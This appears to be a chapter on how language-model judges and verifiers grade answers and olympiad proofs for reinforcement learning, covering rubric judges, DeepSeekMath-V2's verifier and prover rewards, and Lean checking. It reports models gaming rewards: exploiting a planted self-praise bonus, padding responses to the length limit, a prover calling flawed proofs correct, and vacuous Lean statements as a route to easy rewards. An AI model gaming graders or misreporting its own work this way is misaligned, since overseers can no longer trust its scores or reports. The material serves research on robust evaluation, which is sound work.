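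Consistency alone isn't a reason to trust a judge. In *RAR^2* (2026), a judge graded the same responses repeatedly, and its verdicts were unstable on more than 40% of HealthBench criteria. Having the judge always output its most probable wording made the verdicts more stable but reduced agreement with experts by more than 15%.

The evidence for missing criteria is the panel's judgments without rubrics, and none of these figures validates them. Models can disagree sharply on such judgments. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared science answers from a trained and an untrained model. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answers 90.3% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them 1.2% of the time. In medicine both judges usually chose the untrained model's answers (93.6% and 65.7% of the time, respectively), so the case for missing criteria is stronger there.

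*Rubric Dropout* answers the objection differently. If the independent judge were only stricter by a constant amount, its score would not have fallen while the training judge's score rose. But the paper acknowledges that a judge biased against the style the policy was moving towards could produce this pattern, so it also examines the responses. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every late response from the ordinary run reached the length limit.

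Researchers can also avoid the question of who is right by planting the error themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A model judged the HealthBench responses here too, but the last two runs differed only in the planted bonus.

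Mahmoud and colleagues describe a way to check training without a judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those responses without the rubric. If training is working, this probability should rise, because the policy is learning to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. With the strong judge, this measure improved until the end of training, but with the weak judge it peaked midway, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the best score the model reached without the rubric when trained with the weak judge.

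## Marking mathematical proofs

A question that asks for a proof already contains the conclusion, so an answer matcher would give full marks to a solution that only copied that conclusion. The grader has to read the argument, as markers do at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary school students with six problems worth 7 points each.

### Seven points for a proof

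The IMO calls its markers coordinators. vEnhance (2025), who has done the job, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organisers set a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, covering typical kinds of partial progress. Coordinators then agree the marks with the national team leaders. They also consult each other to keep the marks consistent, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*. The same post criticises AI companies for asking coordinators to assess model-written solutions on the spot at a closing party, without any of these safeguards.

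IMO marking schemes are confidential, but *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* prints a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 American olympiad (USAMO), which uses the same scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the scheme from a reference solution. In the problem, P is a polynomial of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k below n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a root that isn't real.

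The solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction.

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Show that it is enough to consider n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Divide P by each of its n linear factors in turn. Each quotient has a zero coefficient, but never the first or the last, which leaves n − 2 positions. Two quotients must therefore have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Remove both of those factors from P, and show that the remaining polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
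| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The third step is a short calculation with the two factors, $x+r_1$ and $x+r_2$, and the coefficient $b_m$ of $x^m$ in the remaining polynomial. The shared zero means that $r_1b_m+b_{m-1}=0$ and $r_2b_m+b_{m-1}=0$. Subtracting gives $(r_1-r_2)\,b_m=0$. Since the roots differ, $b_m=0$, and so $b_{m-1}=0$ too. A student who never mentions that the roots differ loses a point.

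A solution that stops after the second step gets 3 points, and one with a flawed proof of the last step gets at most 5. Quoting theorems, checking particular cases and remarking that no root is zero all earn nothing. At the IMC, another proof contest, the 2026 scheme for a problem marked out of 10 similarly gives no marks for merely mentioning a relevant theorem and deducts 1 mark for minor errors.

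Human olympiad markers often give less for unfinished work than this scheme does. At the USAMO they first decide whether a solution has all the main ideas. If it does, they start from 7 and deduct a little for faults. If it doesn't, they start from 0 and add a little for real progress. Scores of 3 and 4 are therefore rare, and a two-part problem might be worth 7 points in full but only 2 for either half alone. vEnhance defends this kind of marking because it leaves students with one good strategy, solving as many problems as possible, and calls a scheme that rewards knowledge of the marking "exploitable". The Michigan State engineers had the same worry about students who collected marks for fragments.

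The difference would also matter in training. Suppose a policy writes four proofs for this problem, and an olympiad marker who regards the last step as a main idea gives them 7, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the marks under three rules, with GRPO's advantages in brackets.

| Proof | All or nothing | Points added up | Olympiad style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 (+1.73) | 7 (+1.26) | 7 (+1.67) |
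| Lacks the last step | 0 (−0.58) | 5 (+0.48) | 2 (−0.19) |
| Stops after the second step | 0 (−0.58) | 3 (−0.29) | 1 (−0.56) |
| Checks examples only | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.45) | 0 (−0.93) |

Adding up the points makes the unfinished proof more likely even though the policy can already write a complete one, while Olympiad marking makes it slightly less likely. But if the policy can't yet finish the problem and its attempts are marked 2, 1, 0 and 0, the best attempt gets an advantage of +1.51, whereas all-or-nothing marking gives no signal.

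### A verifier, a second check and a prover

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, to write proofs using marks from another model, the verifier. The verifier has no reference solution or problem-specific scheme. It gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 for one with fatal errors or severe gaps. This scale is closer to the Michigan State rule of 100%, 80% and 0 than to a rubric, since a promising start alone earns nothing.

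The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 proof problems from a contest website, had an earlier model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. The team used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list a proof's faults and then score it. For a correctly formatted response, the reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the expert's score and $s'$ was the verifier's.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invented every fault it reports, much as solution C earned full marks for 467. The team therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

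$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\left(1-|s'-s|\right)\cdot m$$

where $m$ is the meta-verifier's mark for the analysis. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier measured that improvement itself, after the verifier had trained on its marks, so the figure may be too favourable.

Judges in other fields have the same fault. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (ACL 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues found that reward models and LLM judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They measured "rationale consistency", which is how well a judge's reasons match those of people. Leading models with similar verdict accuracy differed on this measure, and it declined when a judge was trained on verdicts alone. Training on both reasons and verdicts reversed the decline and beat verdict-only training by an average of 5% on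 two tests of judges. A policy trained with the improved judge also did 7% better on creative writing. The study covers reward models in general, not proof graders, but it suggests that answer matching can teach judges, as well as policies, to skip the reasoning.

DeepSeek then trained the prover. A model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to declare the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. So the prover's reward covers both parts:

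$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\left(0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m\right)$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the prover gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's mark for the prover's self-assessment. The rewards in the table are the highest possible because they are calculated for a response with the right format and full marks for self-assessment.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
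|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If all four proofs in a group fail and only one response admits it, that response has an advantage of +1.73. The group trains the policy to admit when a proof has failed, but not to prove the theorem.

The prover gains nothing by failing deliberately under this reward. Suppose a proof has probability $p$ of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. On average, claiming success earns $p$ and admitting failure earns $0.24+0.52p$, which is lowest, at 0.24, when the proof is certain to fail. The two are equal at $p=0.5$, so the prover earns more by claiming success whenever its proof is more likely right than wrong. Unlike the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues, this reward doesn't encourage the model to report how confident it is.

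As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults, and gave the proof the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof got 1. In the last two rounds of training, these scores entirely replaced human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the scores agreed well with expert judgments.

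The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, which is a gold-medal score. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for university students, where the best human score that year was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, which the model had produced through a long search. It started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect the verifier's skill at selecting proofs as well as what the prover learned. The team didn't report results for a prover trained without the self-assessment reward, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

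### How closely judges agree with experts

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written solutions to 145 contest problems. Five people with olympiad or Putnam experience marked the solutions from 0 to 7. The table gives the average distance, in points, between a judge's mark and the expert's.

| Judge | Scheme and reference solution | Scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
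|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. Given both, o3 scored within a point of the expert 76.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% when given neither. Experts who marked the same solution were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader, the best grader in the study, took the median of five o3 scores produced this way and reduced the average error to 0.93.

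o3 and the experts agreed partly because they used the same scheme. When o3 was given a different model-written scheme, it agreed with them less. The experts considered around 85% of the schemes good, so a judge that follows its scheme closely will sometimes follow a bad one.

Without a marking scheme and reference solution, o3 gave weak proofs about 1.7 points more and strong proofs about 0.8 points less than it did with them. In training, GRPO cancels out leniency that raises every score equally, but these shifts bring the scores of weak and strong proofs closer together, so random errors can more easily reverse their order.

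Newer judges still have trouble grading proofs with subtle faults. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems to produce 48 faulty or partly faulty proofs. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a marking scheme and reference solution, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. With the scheme and solution, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were about 1.4 points too high on average and Kimi-K2.5's about 2.2.

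The paper's own method has the model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge which argument is fairest. It raised Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best ordinary judge in that comparison, stayed at 0.66. The test used only six problems, and planted errors in otherwise polished proofs are probably harder to spot than a typical model's mistakes. But a policy trained against a judge may learn to write polished proofs with errors that are hard to spot.

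Language models judge proofs better when they only have to pass or fail them. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave the judges a reference solution and had them score each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7, with 6 or more as a pass. On 200 human-marked proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human markers 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, at about a hundredth of the cost. A judge that failed every proof would have scored 71.5%. The expensive judges were still better at ranking proofs by quality, which partial marks require.

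On the full set of 1,000 proofs, passing a proof only when three cheap judges agreed gave the fewest false passes, but human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. That share depends on the proportion of proofs that are good. Grayzel's figures imply that in this set, where about a third are good, the rule passes about 78% of good proofs and 7% of bad ones. If only 5% of a policy's proofs on a hard problem were good and these rates stayed the same, more than three-fifths of the proofs that passed would be wrong.

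The wording of the marking scheme also matters. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the marking of models' solutions to USAMO 2026, reports that small phrasing problems often misled the model judges and were a major source of disagreement with people. Three leading models marked each solution. When their marks were within a point of each other, the pipeline took the lowest, because judges tend to be too generous. People then reviewed every solution.

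### Training with partial marks

A grader that scores partial progress more accurately should train models better, but most of the evidence comes from choosing among finished proofs rather than from training. When ProofGrader picked the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, its choices averaged 4.14 points. A judge that only marked proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and perfect human selection would have averaged 4.62. Much of the gap between the two graders arises because the binary judge can't rank the proofs it accepts. ProofGrader also used a marking scheme and read each proof five times, so the comparison exaggerates the value of the finer scale.

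*QED-Nano* trained with partial marks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote seven-point marking schemes for about 5,000 problems, and the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B applied them. *QED-Nano* compared this judge with other graders after subtracting each problem's average mark, because GRPO does the same. On human-marked proofs, the chosen judge's adjusted marks were still off by 1.21 points on average. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter policy's scores after each stage, as marked by Gemini 3 Pro.

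| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Final-answer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on partial marks | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench, while training on partial marks accounts for most of the later gains elsewhere. An experienced human marker read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking, though Gemini's marks were occasionally a little high. The marker also found that the starting model's proofs often had obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning, and linked these to the model's heavy training on final answers.

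Pushing for rigour sometimes makes final answers less accurate. The team tried a procedure that repeatedly criticises and rewrites a proof, and on final-answer problems it lowered QED-Nano's accuracy from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure rejected solutions that skipped details but reached the right answer, and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were wrong more often. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model.

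None of these results is from a comparison of provers that differ only in whether they were trained on partial or all-or-nothing marks. The closest comparison comes from proofs written as computer code.

### Proofs that a program checks

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in the talk *Lean* that the checking relies on a small trusted core, and that anyone can export a proof and check it independently.

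All-or-nothing grading can take the process into account. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, just as an answer matcher accepts or rejects an answer, but Lean checks every step first. If the four solutions to the divisibility problem were written in Lean as proofs that their answers are right, A would pass. B and D would fail because their answers are false, and C would fail because it doesn't justify its leap.

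Lean would also accept a valid proof that gives little insight into why the result holds, such as one that tests all 1,000 numbers one by one. A policy trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs might learn to prefer this kind where it works.

Like other all-or-nothing graders, Lean gives no signal when every attempt fails. However, a Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, and the checker can report which of them worked before the first error. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewarded both the whole proof and its individual tactics, and the policy learned more from the combination than from either reward alone. The method worked best when the credit for a tactic went to its first token, which names the kind of step, such as "apply". This supports adding partial marks to a strict final verdict rather than replacing it. The marks also differ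 from an olympiad marker's, because a tactic can be valid without bringing the proof closer to its goal.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n+b^n\ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge 3$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

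The post applies this test to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

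An expert can usually compare a short statement with the paper quickly, but some statements are very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library, whose code human experts check. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports meeting no one who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

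That is reasonable if mistakes in the definitions are accidental, because many accidental mistakes, like the zero in Fermat's theorem, make a statement false and so impossible to prove. The argument would be poor for a policy that writes its own statements and gets a reward for each one it proves. False statements would earn nothing, but a statement with an extra condition that no number satisfies is easy to prove, so training would favour mistakes that make theorems easier. A trainer can prevent this by choosing the statements in advance, provided someone has checked them.
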